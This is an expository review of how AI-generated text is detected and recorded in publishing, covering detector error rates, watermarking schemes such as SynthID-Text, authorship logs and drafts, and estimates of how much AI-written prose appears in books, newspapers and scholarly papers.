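In an experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, giving a simple classifier two independent passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. Their main example is a social media account, where a detector can examine many posts. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) extends the theory to machine text that contains some human-like writing. Its formula implies that a text that is half human-like requires about four times as much material for the same confidence.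 This result also assumes that the pieces of the longer text are independent.

A book by one author doesn't meet that assumption, because all 300 passages share her vocabulary, genre and copy-editor. Suppose she has always used the telltale habit in 55% of her passages, as some people will when the human average is 45%. A detector would flag her 55% of the time based on one passage, and about 96% of the time based on all 300. The extra text gives a more precise measurement of how she writes, but it doesn't show why she writes that way.

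Chakraborty and colleagues also extend their result to dependent passages, such as sentences on the same topic. Detection then requires more text, and the extra amount grows with the size of each group of related passages and with how strongly they depend on one another. If an entire book is one such group, the amount required grows with the book, so even a very long manuscript may not contain enough.

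The author's earlier work is better extra evidence than more pages of the same manuscript. If a detector flags a fifth of her new novel but nothing in two she published before 2022, her natural style is unlikely to explain the flags.

### One average, many kinds of writer

Garland, whose paper concerns university students, objects that the usual theory treats human writing as a single source to compare with AI text. An assessor faces many writers with different habits and doesn't know the habits of the person who submitted the text. Some people, such as those working in a second language, may write much more like a model than others do.

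Garland shows that a detector's average false positive rate is at least the share of writers whose style is close to the model's, multiplied by the difference between the detector's catch rate and those writers' distance from the model. If 10% of students are within a total variation distance of 0.05 and the detector catches 80% of AI text, the average false positive rate is at least 0.10 × 0.75, or 7.5%. Protecting every individual is harder. If the closest writer is at a distance of 0.05 and nobody may face a false positive rate above 1%, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI text.

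Garland's numbers are illustrative, and they look too pessimistic for the best current detectors. On the texts that Desai and colleagues collected, Pangram's false positive rate was at most about 0.03%. With that rate and Pangram's 96.7% catch rate, the same inequality suggests that no more than about one in 3,000 of those human texts came from writers whose prose is so close to the model's. But public test collections may leave out the people most at risk of being falsely flagged.

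A detector with a low average false positive rate can also have a high rate for a small group of authors. The detector with the 0.5% rate might wrongly flag one in 200 human-written manuscripts from every group, or 10% of those from one author in 20 and none from the rest. Suppose 50 of the publisher's 1,000 manuscripts come from that small group, and five of the 50 are LLM-drafted. The detector would correctly flag four or five of the LLM-drafted manuscripts and wrongly flag four or five of the 45 human-written ones. Its flags would be right about half the time for these authors, compared with 95% of the time across all 1,000 manuscripts.

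Garland recommends that institutions test a detector on known human writing, separately for each group and type of task, before using it. A publisher could do this with books from before 2022, sorted by genre and by whether they are translations. To show that a group's false positive rate is below 0.5%, the publisher would need about 600 passages from that group with no false flags, preferably by many different authors.

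### Errors across 300 windows

A detector that splits a 120,000-word book into 400-word windows classifies 300 windows, and it could get any of them wrong. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of human-written windows and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in an entirely human-written book is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. If it wrongly flags 1% of windows, the chance is about 95%.

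| Error per window | Average number of false flags | At least 1 | At least 5 | At least 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 26% | 0.002% | almost never |
| 1% | 3 | 95% | 18% | 0.1% |

Isley and colleagues saw false positives add up across each applicant's essays. Among applicants from before ChatGPT who each submitted at least five essays, 0.8% had at least one that GPTZero confidently labelled AI, and 0.3% had at least one that Pangram labelled AI. The rates per essay were lower.

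The effect also matters for the survey of self-published books by Chakrabarty and colleagues, in which a single flagged window moves a book from "no AI text" to "light AI text". They cite a false positive rate of 0.04% for the detector version they used. If that rate held for each window and errors were independent, about 11% of human-written books with 300 windows would have at least one false flag. The "light" group held 17% of the books, and on these assumptions false flags could account for nearly half of it.

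A publisher can limit these errors by making the test for each window stricter. *TextSeal* (2026), which describes a way to find passages carrying a hidden statistical mark, uses a standard correction that divides the tolerated error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of flagging a human-written book to at most 1%, a publisher testing 300 windows could allow each an error rate of at most one in 30,000. This works even if the errors are not independent, but a detector that strict would miss more AI text. Requiring several flagged windows before flagging a book is usually more practical.

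Error rates measured on long documents also don't carry over to short windows. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200-token human texts, then applied it to 10-token passages. Binoculars flagged 29% of the human passages, while a detector based on raw word probabilities flagged 1%. The last window of a chapter can be only a few dozen words long, so a flag there deserves little weight.

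The table's figures for five or ten flags depend heavily on the assumption that false flags on different windows are independent. Suppose instead that the detector wrongly flags 10% of the windows by one author in 100 and none by the others, which still averages 0.1%. Only 1% of honest books would then contain any false flags, instead of 26%, but those books would contain about 30 each. If false flags were independent, an honest author's book would practically never get that many.

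A few scattered flags in a long book are weak evidence of LLM drafting. So is a book-level figure of 1% or 2%, or agreement between two versions of the same detector. "AI-assisted" labels are also weak evidence of drafting, because polishing can produce them.

A long unbroken run of flagged windows is much stronger evidence of LLM drafting. If each window had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, only about one human-written book in 3,000 would have even three flagged windows in a row. The evidence is strongest when the run starts and stops at chapter breaks, a detector of a different design flags the same pages, and the author's older books aren't flagged. Someone still has to read those pages, because a chapter written as a legal contract, or one that quotes a famous document at length, could produce the same run. A book without flags may still be LLM-drafted if the writer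 used a model trained to imitate a particular style.

### From the words to the person

Even the strongest pattern is evidence only about wording. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, separates four claims that people tend to treat as one: the text resembles machine writing, a model produced it, this particular person used a model, and this person broke a rule. Each claim needs evidence beyond what supports the one before it. A run of flagged chapters may justify the claim that a model produced the text without showing whether the author, a ghostwriter or a translator used it.

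Schnell also explains that, by Bayes' theorem, we can be certain a text is AI-written only if no human could have written it, which is hard to maintain about ordinary prose. This objection is weaker than it may seem, because publishers seldom act on certainty, and Schnell accepts that a text can be powerful evidence of AI authorship if a model was far more likely than a person to produce it. The later steps are harder, because many different writing processes can produce the same words.

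Schnell compares the detector with the questioner in Alan Turing's imitation game, a 1950 thought experiment in which someone exchanges written messages with an unseen person or machine. Turing's questioner can follow up on a strange answer, while a detector has only the finished text. A publisher can partly make up for this by asking an author why a scene is where it is, where a detail came from, or how the chapter would change if a character knew the secret earlier. The answers provide evidence beyond the text, but an honest author may answer badly because of nervousness or a poor memory.

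### Matching the evidence to the rule

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, propose starting from the last of those claims. They argue that academic conferences and journals should ask whether the evidence is better explained by a way of working that their rules permit or by one that they prohibit. Looking for any AI text at all is then the special case in which the rules ban all of it.

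Their example is peer review, where experts assess papers in confidence. Most venues' rules allow a reviewer to write her own assessment and have a model correct the English. A reviewer who pastes the paper into a public chatbot breaks those rules, even if he writes every word of his review himself. Yet a detector would give the first reviewer's text a higher score for AI use.

The proposal has three main requirements:

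1. The venue writes down which uses of AI are permitted for each role and task, and fixes the false positive rate that it will tolerate before it sees any cases. The false positives are people who followed the rules, including those who used AI in permitted ways.
2. The report on a case gives the evidence, its uncertainty and the kind of text on which the test was calibrated. "Insufficient evidence" is an allowed result.
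3. The response rises in steps, from no action through a request for clarification, a structured disclosure and a review by people, up to a sanction. Each step requires more evidence, and the report alone is never enough for a sanction.

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia distinguish four levels of evidence: the text alone, the text with the author's structured disclosure, the text with records from approved tools, and a largely observed writing process. A venue with more of this evidence has to infer less from style.

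Their numbers show why the venue should fix the error rate early. Suppose 1% of 20,000 submissions break the rules, and a detector catches 80% of violations but wrongly flags 1% of compliant authors. It would catch 160 violators and accuse 198 people who complied. If the venue loosened the threshold until the detector flagged 5% of compliant authors, it would accuse 990.

Suppose a publisher forbids LLM drafting but allows authors to polish their own sentences with a model. A flag on a polished manuscript is then a false positive. In the test by Karr and colleagues, Pangram flagged 64% of older abstracts that a model had lightly edited. If all 900 honest authors in the first example had polished their manuscripts and the detector flagged those manuscripts at the same rate, it would flag 576 of them along with 90 LLM-drafted manuscripts. Fewer than one in seven flagged manuscripts would be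 LLM-drafted. The rate may differ for novels, and a publisher could use a detector that separates editing from drafting, but it would have to measure that detector's errors on polished manuscripts.

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia have not tested the framework on real cases, and they acknowledge that it is hard to carry out because rules are ambiguous and people conceal what they did. Collecting records of how someone writes also intrudes on private work, and they warn that a venue logging reviewers' keystrokes would replace one governance failure with another.

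## Can the origin of a text be recorded instead of inferred?

Detectors judge a text by its finished wording, so they can misjudge an author whose natural style resembles a model's. A record made during the writing would avoid that problem. The company that runs a language model can add a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's word choices that software can recognise later. Authors can keep dated drafts or run software that logs their typing.

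### How a watermark gets into the words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the "green list" scheme, which is the easiest to follow. Before the model writes each token, the software takes three steps:

1. It combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator. The same token and key always produce the same numbers.
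2. It uses those numbers to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green share, written γ, might be a quarter.
3. It multiplies the odds of every green token by a fixed factor, then draws the next token as usual.

In the earlier example, the model gives "hallway" a probability of 0.40, "room" 0.30, "street" 0.20 and "orchard" 0.10. If "street" is the green word, the software multiplies its weight by about 7.4 at one of the paper's settings, which raises its probability from 0.20 to about 0.65. After a different preceding word, "orchard" might be green instead, so a reader sees no pattern.

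Sometimes only one word fits. After "Barack", a model might give "Obama" a probability of 99%. Even if "Obama" were red and every alternative green, the model would still choose it about 93% of the time. The sentence stays correct, but that position adds almost nothing to the watermark.

To check a text, the software needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at every position, counts the green tokens and calculates a score:

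z = (green count − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens, and γT is the number of green tokens expected by chance. The square root is the standard deviation of the green count. In a 200-token passage with γ = 0.25, the expected number is 50. If the software finds 80, z is 30 ÷ √37.5, or about 4.9. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, and about three in 100,000 texts written without the key would exceed it.

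They tested a version with half the vocabulary green and caught 98.4% of 200-token texts. The misses were mainly predictable passages, typically where the model had recited human writing from its training data.

A watermark's false positive rate follows from the random split of the vocabulary and does not depend on style, whereas a detector's can be far higher for some authors than for others. An author who often uses "underscores" is no more likely than anyone else to use green words. The chance of any false alarm across the 300 windows of a long novel would be below 1%.

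Repetition is the main exception. If the second word of a character's full name happens to be green after the first, a novel that uses the full name 400 times gains 400 green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues solve this by counting each repeated pair only once.

### Google's version

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a method developed at Google DeepMind. SynthID-Text keeps the model's probabilities but changes how the software draws from them. The software draws several candidates for the next token, say eight, according to those probabilities. The key and the preceding four tokens then determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate in each round of a knockout tournament. Candidates compete in pairs, the higher score wins, and the software breaks ties at random. With eight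 candidates, the winner of the third round becomes the next token. The researchers generally used 30 rounds in their experiments.

To check a text, the software averages the scores of its words. Unmarked text averages about one half, and marked text scores higher.

The tournament can preserve the model's word probabilities on average. For example, suppose the model gives "hallway" a 40% probability and a single round compares two candidates. If "hallway" scores 1 and the other words score 0, it wins when at least one candidate is "hallway", a 64% chance. If it scores 0 and the others score 1, it wins only when both candidates are "hallway", a 16% chance. The two cases are equally likely, so its overall chance is still 40%. The green list scheme has no such guarantee, so a strong watermark can push a model towards odd wording.

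Google then tested the method on live Gemini users, giving some marked answers and others unmarked ones. It compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on nearly 20 million responses and found no significant difference. The test measured whether the mark makes answers worse, so it gives little evidence of how well the mark survives in a book that an author and an editor have revised.

### Who marks text in 2026

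Three of the largest providers have introduced text watermarks or announced them.

| Provider | Method | Text that carries the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Text from the Gemini app and website, since 2024 |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Output of 19 Claude models worldwide, beginning in August 2026 |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, announced in October 2026; other developers' products only if they switch it on |

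Google DeepMind describes the marking of Gemini text on its site. Anthropic and OpenAI both acted because of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to make generated text recognisable by machine. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains Anthropic's method, and the help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models it applies to. Six older models on the list may not reliably add the mark if a developer changes settings such as the temperature.

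OpenAI announced on 5 October 2026, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, that it would start marking text in the EU within weeks. It called text watermarking an early technology "with significant limitations". Developers anywhere can already turn the watermark on for some models, though it is off by default, and OpenAI plans to open-source the technique, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *ChatGPT推出文字水印，GPT-6提速50%* (2026).

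A publisher can't simply run a manuscript through these systems, because access is limited. Anthropic's detection service is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational bodies, and for selected companies that have to check their own output. Anthropic doesn't name book publishers among its examples. OpenAI is giving access to researchers first.

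Outsiders also cannot easily check for a watermark without the provider's help. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, applied a published test for detecting a watermark without the key. It detected SynthID-Text on a model that he had watermarked himself, but in ten configurations it detected nothing on a Claude model that Anthropic says is watermarked. He warns that such a result does not prove the watermark is absent, and concludes that only the provider's own detector could settle whether a response carries one.

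### What weakens a mark, and what it shows

A text carries a watermark only if whoever runs the model adds it. SynthID-Text changes how tokens are sampled and leaves the model unchanged, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the watermarking step. A writer who trains such a model on one novelist's books would therefore avoid the watermark and probably the detectors too.

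Each key also works for only one provider. Anthropic's check can estimate whether Claude was involved in a text, but it can't recognise text from ChatGPT or Gemini, or confirm that a person wrote the text. A publisher would need access to every provider's service. Even then, a novel that someone drafted with Claude in spring 2026 would go undetected, because Anthropic did not start marking Claude's text until August.

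Short passages and rewording weaken the signal, as *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (Sharma, 2026) reports for OpenAI's system. The green list formula gives the size of the effect. The table assumes that 40% of tokens in the original machine text are green, as in the worked example, and that an editor replaces scattered tokens without knowing the key.

| Passage | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens found | z |
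|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens, unedited | 12.5 | 20 | 2.4 |
| 200 tokens, unedited | 50 | 80 | 4.9 |
| 200 tokens, 40% replaced | 50 | 61 | 1.8 |
| 3,000 tokens, 40% replaced | 750 | 912 | 6.8 |

Replacing 40% of the tokens spoils more than 40% of the watermark checks, because the check at each position also depends on the previous token. Both tokens survive in only 36% of neighbouring pairs (0.6 × 0.6). In Google's experiments, SynthID-Text used the preceding four tokens, so one changed word can spoil the check at five positions. Scattered edits therefore weaken it more than rewriting some paragraphs and leaving others alone.

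The last row matters most for books, because a chapter can still carry a clear mark after revision that would hide it in a single page. But translation replaces every word, so marked text loses its mark when a person translates it, and a human novel translated by Claude carries Claude's mark throughout.

A mark can therefore appear in a book that a person composed. *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) warned that press offices that use Claude only to clean up their own press releases could stamp them with an AI signature. Anthropic replies in effect that this depends on how many words Claude chooses. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, it may change too little for the mark to be detected. If it rewords the text heavily, the mark would be detectable, but Anthropic accepts that the mark would not show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily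 edited it.

A detected watermark is stronger evidence than a detector's score that a particular company's model produced the wording. Like the score, it doesn't show whether the model drafted the text or only edited it, and it doesn't identify the user. If no watermark is found, a person could have written the text, but it could also have come from a model that adds no watermark or been revised enough to remove one.

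Providers could also keep a copy of everything their models write and search it for matches to a given text. Dathathri and colleagues point out that this would require companies to coordinate and to store every user's exchanges with the model, which raises privacy concerns.

### Recording the act of writing

Authors who wrote their own books gain little from watermarks, because a missing watermark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. Several companies now sell these authors a record of the writing process instead. *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of a November 2026 WIRED report on these services, names Workings, Blindproof, Wintertext, Human Ink and ObraVera.

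A version history is a series of dated copies of a document, which many word processors keep automatically. It can show a chapter growing over three weeks, or 3,000 words being added in a single step. The single step looks suspicious, but it may only mean that the author wrote the chapter in another program and pasted it in.

A keystroke log is more detailed. It records each key press and its timing, so someone can replay the pauses, deletions and rewritten sentences.

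A time-stamping service lets an author show that an exact file existed by a certain date, without having published it. The service calculates a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single comma, and stores it with the time. ObraVera's developer concedes that its system can establish who registered a text and when, but not whether AI generated it.

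Max Spero, the chief executive of Pangram, objects that a user can retype AI text word for word or have a program type it. He sells a competing way of checking authorship, but his objection is valid regardless. At 40 words a minute, a person could retype a 90,000-word novel in less than 38 hours, which is little work for someone hoping for a large advance. Steady typing throughout would look odd because a normal log is full of false starts, but a typing program could imitate those too.

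Logs kept honestly also have gaps, because writers move between documents, revise on paper and dictate notes into a phone, and no single program records all of it. The editor that Dycke and colleagues built could separate human from machine wording because participants used the model inside it. A commercial recorder cannot capture what a writer does with a chatbot on another device.

Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, doubts that agents and publishers will widely accept authentication systems that require extra money or time, and expects people to forge the records even if the industry agrees on a standard. Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild, considers it an unreasonable burden to make writers produce extra proof that they are human, and the Guild opposes making authentication tools compulsory.

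### Whether drafts should count

Most accused authors have no keystroke log, so they offer whatever other records they kept. The crime novelist Jerry Falade, who denies using AI, cited time-stamped drafts, notes and dated messages, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026).

Friedman argues that such material proves little to nothing, because a writer who uses AI can also accumulate drafts. She describes a writer who loads her notes, outlines and half-finished chapters into a project in Claude and then, over many conversations, asks it to repair a plot hole in chapter 4, improve the ending or fix the pacing. Each round leaves another draft. A stack of drafts would be good evidence against AI use if, as many people imagine, the writer typed one prompt and received a novel. The notes also help the model do a better job, so a writer with rich process documents may be one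 who used AI well. Friedman therefore advises against making a special effort to create a trail that the writer would not otherwise have.

Drafts can also count against an author. Friedman suggests this may have happened to Thélyson Orélien, since Boréal found what it considered evidence of AI use in early versions of his manuscript.

Other writers take the opposite view, and Friedman reports their outrage that publishers trust a score over an author's own working papers. *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (Illingworth, 2026) argues that a detector score proves nothing, while a dated audit trail shows how someone made a text. Illingworth adds that the trail protects people who use AI honestly, because they can show what the model did and didn't do. The novelist Maureen Avis similarly argues in *Show Your Receipts* (Avis, 2026) that a finished page doesn't show how it was written, so the writer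 has to keep a record. A memoirist writing in Fortune (2026), who openly works with Claude and tracks all seven of their manuscripts in plain-text files, considers this record worth more than ticking a box for a certification mark.

Illingworth goes too far in dismissing scores, since a long run of flagged windows from a good detector is strong evidence about wording. Friedman's examples don't show that drafts are worthless either. Drafts are stronger evidence the more often honest authors can produce them compared with authors who had a model write the book.

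Suppose a flag raises the odds that a manuscript is LLM-drafted to 20 to 1, and the author produces 11 consistent drafts. If 80% of honest authors could do that, but only 2% of authors with machine-drafted books, the drafts would cut the odds to 1 to 2. If 40% of authors with machine-drafted books could do it, the odds would fall only to 10 to 1. Friedman's account of how people now work with AI implies a figure closer to 40%, and cheap tools for producing plausible early versions would push it higher. All these percentages are invented, and any real figure would change as writers learn what publishers ask for.

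The two sides are also partly answering different questions. A publisher with a complete ban wants to know whether AI was used at any stage, and no set of drafts can rule that out. Drafts are more useful to a publisher that forbids LLM drafting but allows LLM polishing, because they can help distinguish the two when the final manuscript alone can't. If the first full draft contains most of the book's scenes in rough sentences that a detector doesn't flag, and flags appear only from the seventh draft on, it is more likely that a person composed the text and a model reworded it.

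A draft's date is more reliable if someone else holds the copy, because an author can more easily change the dates on files in her own computer. The most persuasive draft would be one that an agent, editor or friend received by email before ChatGPT's release. It would come close to proving that no LLM wrote the sentences it contains.

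## How much published prose is LLM-drafted, and how much of it says so?

In 2025, detectors flagged about 9% of American newspaper articles and more than half of new ebooks on Amazon, and word frequencies suggested language-model use in about three-quarters of biomedical papers. Most of these figures include AI-edited prose, so the share drafted by a model is lower. Few authors tell readers that they used AI, except where a venue asks them to.

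### From the flagged share to the true share

A detector can estimate how common machine text is in a large collection even when nobody should rely on its verdict about one text. Some of the flagged texts are LLM-drafted, and the detector flags these at its detection rate (100% minus the false negative rate). The others are human-written, and it flags these at its false positive rate. Together they make up the flagged share:

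flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Rearranging this gives the correction described earlier for estimating a publisher's base rate:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

Medical researchers use this formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), which compares review articles with other research preprints, cites Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen's paper on that problem.

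Suppose a detector with a 0.5% false positive rate and a 90% detection rate flags 9% of a collection. The true share is (9 − 0.5) ÷ (90 − 0.5), or about 9.5%. In a collection of 1,000 articles, about 95 would be LLM-drafted. The detector would miss nine or ten of these and wrongly flag four or five of the other 905, so the errors partly cancel out. Nobody can tell which articles were wrongly flagged, but the estimate doesn't depend on knowing that.

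With 10,000 texts, random variation would move this estimate by only about 0.6 percentage points either way. Errors in the two rates matter more.

Researchers can measure a detector's false positive rate by running it on similar texts from before ChatGPT. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an open version of Pangram on about 490,000 English-language web pages for the Pew Research Center. The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021 and 2022, and 9.35% of those from the first half of 2026. Subtracting the earlier rate gives a true share of about 8.4% if the detector misses no AI-written pages, and more if it misses some.

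The detection rate is much harder to estimate, because it depends on which model the authors used and how they used it. If Pangram 3.3.2 flagged 9% of a journal's abstracts, then at the miss rates Nakajima and Mizuno measured, the true share of LLM-drafted abstracts would be about 10% if everyone who used an LLM had used GPT-5, and about 45% if they had all used Muse-Glimmer.

The main studies of books and newspapers report the flagged share without this correction. Their detectors rarely flag human writing, so their figures are more likely to understate than overstate the share of text that a model wrote or edited.

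The estimate also depends on which texts researchers count. In a sample of web pages collected in July 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing on 10%. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was more than a third.

### Self-published books

Chakrabarty and colleagues matched 14,419 self-published genre novels, released between January 2023 and March 2026, to daily Amazon sales. They ran each chapter through Pangram 3.3 and calculated the share of each book's text windows that Pangram did not label human-written. That share was above a quarter in 20% of the novels, which earned 11.3% of the revenue from pre-orders and the first 90 days on sale. The table shows how these figures change with the cut-off.

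| Share of the book's windows flagged | Share of novels | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 37.1% | 27.5% |
| More than 10% | 24.9% | 15.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 11.3% |
| More than 50% | 15.0% | 7.1% |

The first row is the least reliable, since one false flag can put a book there. False flags are unlikely to explain much of the other rows, and three-quarters of the novels above the 25% cut-off are also above 50%. But the researchers counted "AI-assisted" windows as flagged, so the 20% could include a novelist who wrote her own book and had a model polish every chapter. The 20% probably leaves out most novels written by models fine-tuned on an author's work, which detectors seldom catch.

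The 20% is an average over more than three years of rapid change. Novels above the 25% cut-off made up almost none of the sample's sales in early 2023 and about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. The most successful of these novels brought in $643,000 in its first year, before Amazon's commission.

None of the 14,419 novels tells readers whether it contains AI text. Some of their authors may have told Amazon about AI text, since it requires authors to declare AI-generated text when they upload a book, but Amazon doesn't pass this information on to customers.

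Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found much higher shares using a different method. They first counted new English-language ebooks in all 30 of Amazon's categories. The total stayed at about 100,000 a month from 2020 to mid-2022, then rose to more than 300,000 in late 2025. Travel books grew fastest, with 9.1 times as many releases in their busiest month of 2025 as in their busiest month of 2022.

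The two economists then ran Pangram on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen titles and counted a preview as AI unless Pangram classified it as fully human. The AI share was close to zero until 2022. It rose to 30% during 2023 and 45% during 2024, and passed 60% during 2025.

The growth in releases gives a rough, independent check on Pangram's estimates. If people writing without AI had kept publishing 100,000 books a month, 200,000 of the 300,000 monthly releases in late 2025, or about 67%, would be AI books. Reimers and Waldfogel made this calculation for every month and found results close to the share Pangram detected. The check assumes that AI caused all of the growth, but a badly wrong detector would be unlikely to match it for three years.

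Several differences between the studies explain how one can find 20% and the other more than half:

- **Sales.** Chakrabarty and colleagues left out every title that never ranked among Amazon's 1.5 million best sellers. Reimers and Waldfogel kept books that almost nobody bought, and AI books are more common among those. Their AI books had about 61% fewer ratings than human-written books from the same category and month.
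- **Genre.** One sample contains only novels. The other also includes nonfiction, and the share of AI books was especially high in travel and in computers and technology.
- **Cut-off.** A single AI passage in the preview made a book count as AI for Reimers and Waldfogel. Under a similar rule, the share of AI novels in the other study would be 37%.
- **Period.** The 20% covers releases since January 2023, when few authors were using chatbots. The figure above 60% is for 2025 alone.

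Only about 5% of the previews came back as partly AI, so the rule for mixed previews can't explain much of the gap.

Both results can therefore be correct, because the higher one is closer to the share among new titles uploaded to Amazon and the lower one is closer to the share among genre novels that people buy.

### Books from traditional publishers

There is little evidence on how often traditionally published books contain machine-drafted prose. Only about 0.3% of the novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues scanned, around 40 books, came from traditional publishers. Reimers and Waldfogel's sample covers all kinds of ebook and is mostly self-published. Individual scandals, such as those over Orélien's novel, involve only books that somebody suspected, so they don't show how many others would fail the same check.

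The correction formula would also be less useful here if the true share is low. Suppose models drafted 1% of a publisher's novels, and its detector has a 90% detection rate and a 0.5% false positive rate. The detector would flag about 1.4% of the books. From that figure, the publisher would estimate a true share of about 0.4% if it assumed a 1% false positive rate, and about 1.6% if it assumed a rate of zero. A reliable estimate would require thousands of full texts and a false positive rate measured on edited novels from before 2022.

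### Newspapers

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran an earlier version of Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% AI-generated and 4.0% mixed, about 9.1% in total. Some of the researchers work at Pangram Labs.

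Small newspapers account for most of the flagged articles. The share of articles flagged was 1.7% at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It also varied by subject, from 4.3% for conflict and war to 27.7% for weather, where reports follow a template. Among owners, it was above 15% at Boone Newsmedia and below 1% at Hearst.

Signs of AI appeared in 31% of articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, compared with 8% of English ones. Machine translation is unlikely to explain the gap. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages, translation was far more likely to hide signs of AI than to create them.

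The researchers also collected opinion pieces from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. In summer 2025, Pangram flagged 4.56% of these papers' opinion pieces, 6.4 times the 0.71% rate for their other articles. The ratio was about 10 at the *Post* and 1.6 at the *Times*. Guest contributors such as politicians, executives and scientists were the heaviest users of LLMs, while Pangram flagged less than 0.5% of veteran columnists' pieces.

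The cut-off matters a great deal for these three papers because about 86% of the flagged articles were labelled "mixed". If only pieces labelled fully AI-generated counted, the flagged share of opinion pieces would fall from 4.56% to about 0.6%. A mixed label can mean that a model wrote some paragraphs or that it reworded them, and the researchers say they can't tell which. The AI-generated text could also come from someone the article quotes. In one local story that Pangram labelled human-written overall, a quotation appeared to be AI-generated, probably because the person quoted had used a chatbot to write it.

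False positives can explain very little of the 9.1%, since Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, or 0.1%. Subtracting that rate from the figures for opinion and news raises the ratio between them from 6.4 to about 7.3. The detection rate does not affect the ratio as long as it is the same for both kinds of article.

The researchers compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. GPTZero gave the same label to 98.4% of the human group but only 78.4% of the AI group. If those rates held for the whole collection, GPTZero would flag about 7.1% of all articles that Pangram also flagged, and another 1.5% that Pangram had labelled human. The total of about 8.6% would be close to Pangram's 9.1%, but the two detectors would disagree about thousands of articles.

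To measure disclosure, the researchers read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Only seven (3.5%) mentioned the use of AI. If Pangram's false positive rate is 0.1%, only about two of the 200 would be false flags, too few to explain the lack of disclosure. Some writers may have used a model only to edit, which many people wouldn't think of disclosing. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI.

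### Scholarly papers

Most recent estimates for scholarly papers come from measuring the excess use of words that language models favor, so they depend on a word list and a forecast of human usage instead of a detector. The estimates differ widely, as the table shows. Kyle Siler compared how often marker words appear per 1,000 words before and after 2022 in full papers from four publishers. The other figures come from Holzwarth and colleagues, who studied open-access biomedical papers.

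| Estimate | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siler, full papers | 12% | 36% | 57% | not given |
| Holzwarth and colleagues, full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues, abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues, random 255-word passages | 7% | 21% | 36% | 40% |

The 89% and the 40% describe the same papers. A paper counts towards the 89% if its authors used a model on any part of it. The 40% is the chance that they used one on a given passage of about a page. Authors used models more in discussion sections, where the estimate is 68% per passage, than in methods sections, where it is 32%.

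*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, by Gray, puts the 2024 share at just over 10% of papers in all fields, compared with the 52% in the table. Gray's figure is a minimum, like the one from Kobak and colleagues, whose calculation Holzwarth and colleagues tightened. Holzwarth and colleagues tested their method on simulated collections with known true shares, and it was never off by more than two percentage points. The simulation can't test their main assumption, that human vocabulary would have kept following its 2018–2022 trend. The estimates are too high if researchers have picked up marker words from reading AI prose, and too low if they avoid those words.

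Surveys support the idea that use is very common, though little of it may be drafting. Holzwarth and colleagues report that more than 70% of respondents to a 2025 survey by the publisher Wiley had used a language model for help with writing. In another survey in their collection, from spring 2024, 28% of 5,229 researchers had used AI to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. That survey is old and relies on self-reports, but word counts can't distinguish editing from drafting at all.

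Classifiers give lower figures for some kinds of academic text. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) applied one to project summaries from Japan's main public research grant programme. The classifier flagged 5.6% of the 12,447 summaries for fiscal year 2025 and 19.2% of the 12,101 for 2026. Nearly all the scores were close to either 0% or 100%, so moving the cut-off would change little. The rate was close to zero for 2022, which suggests few false positives. The number of LLM-edited summaries it missed is unknown, and a detector that rarely flags light editing would find less than a word count does.

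### What scholarly authors declare

Declarations of AI use are easier to count than AI use itself, because they don't have to be inferred from style. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) searched 1.8 million engineering articles for statements that the authors had used an AI tool on the text. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) did the same for two computer science conferences, ICLR and EMNLP.

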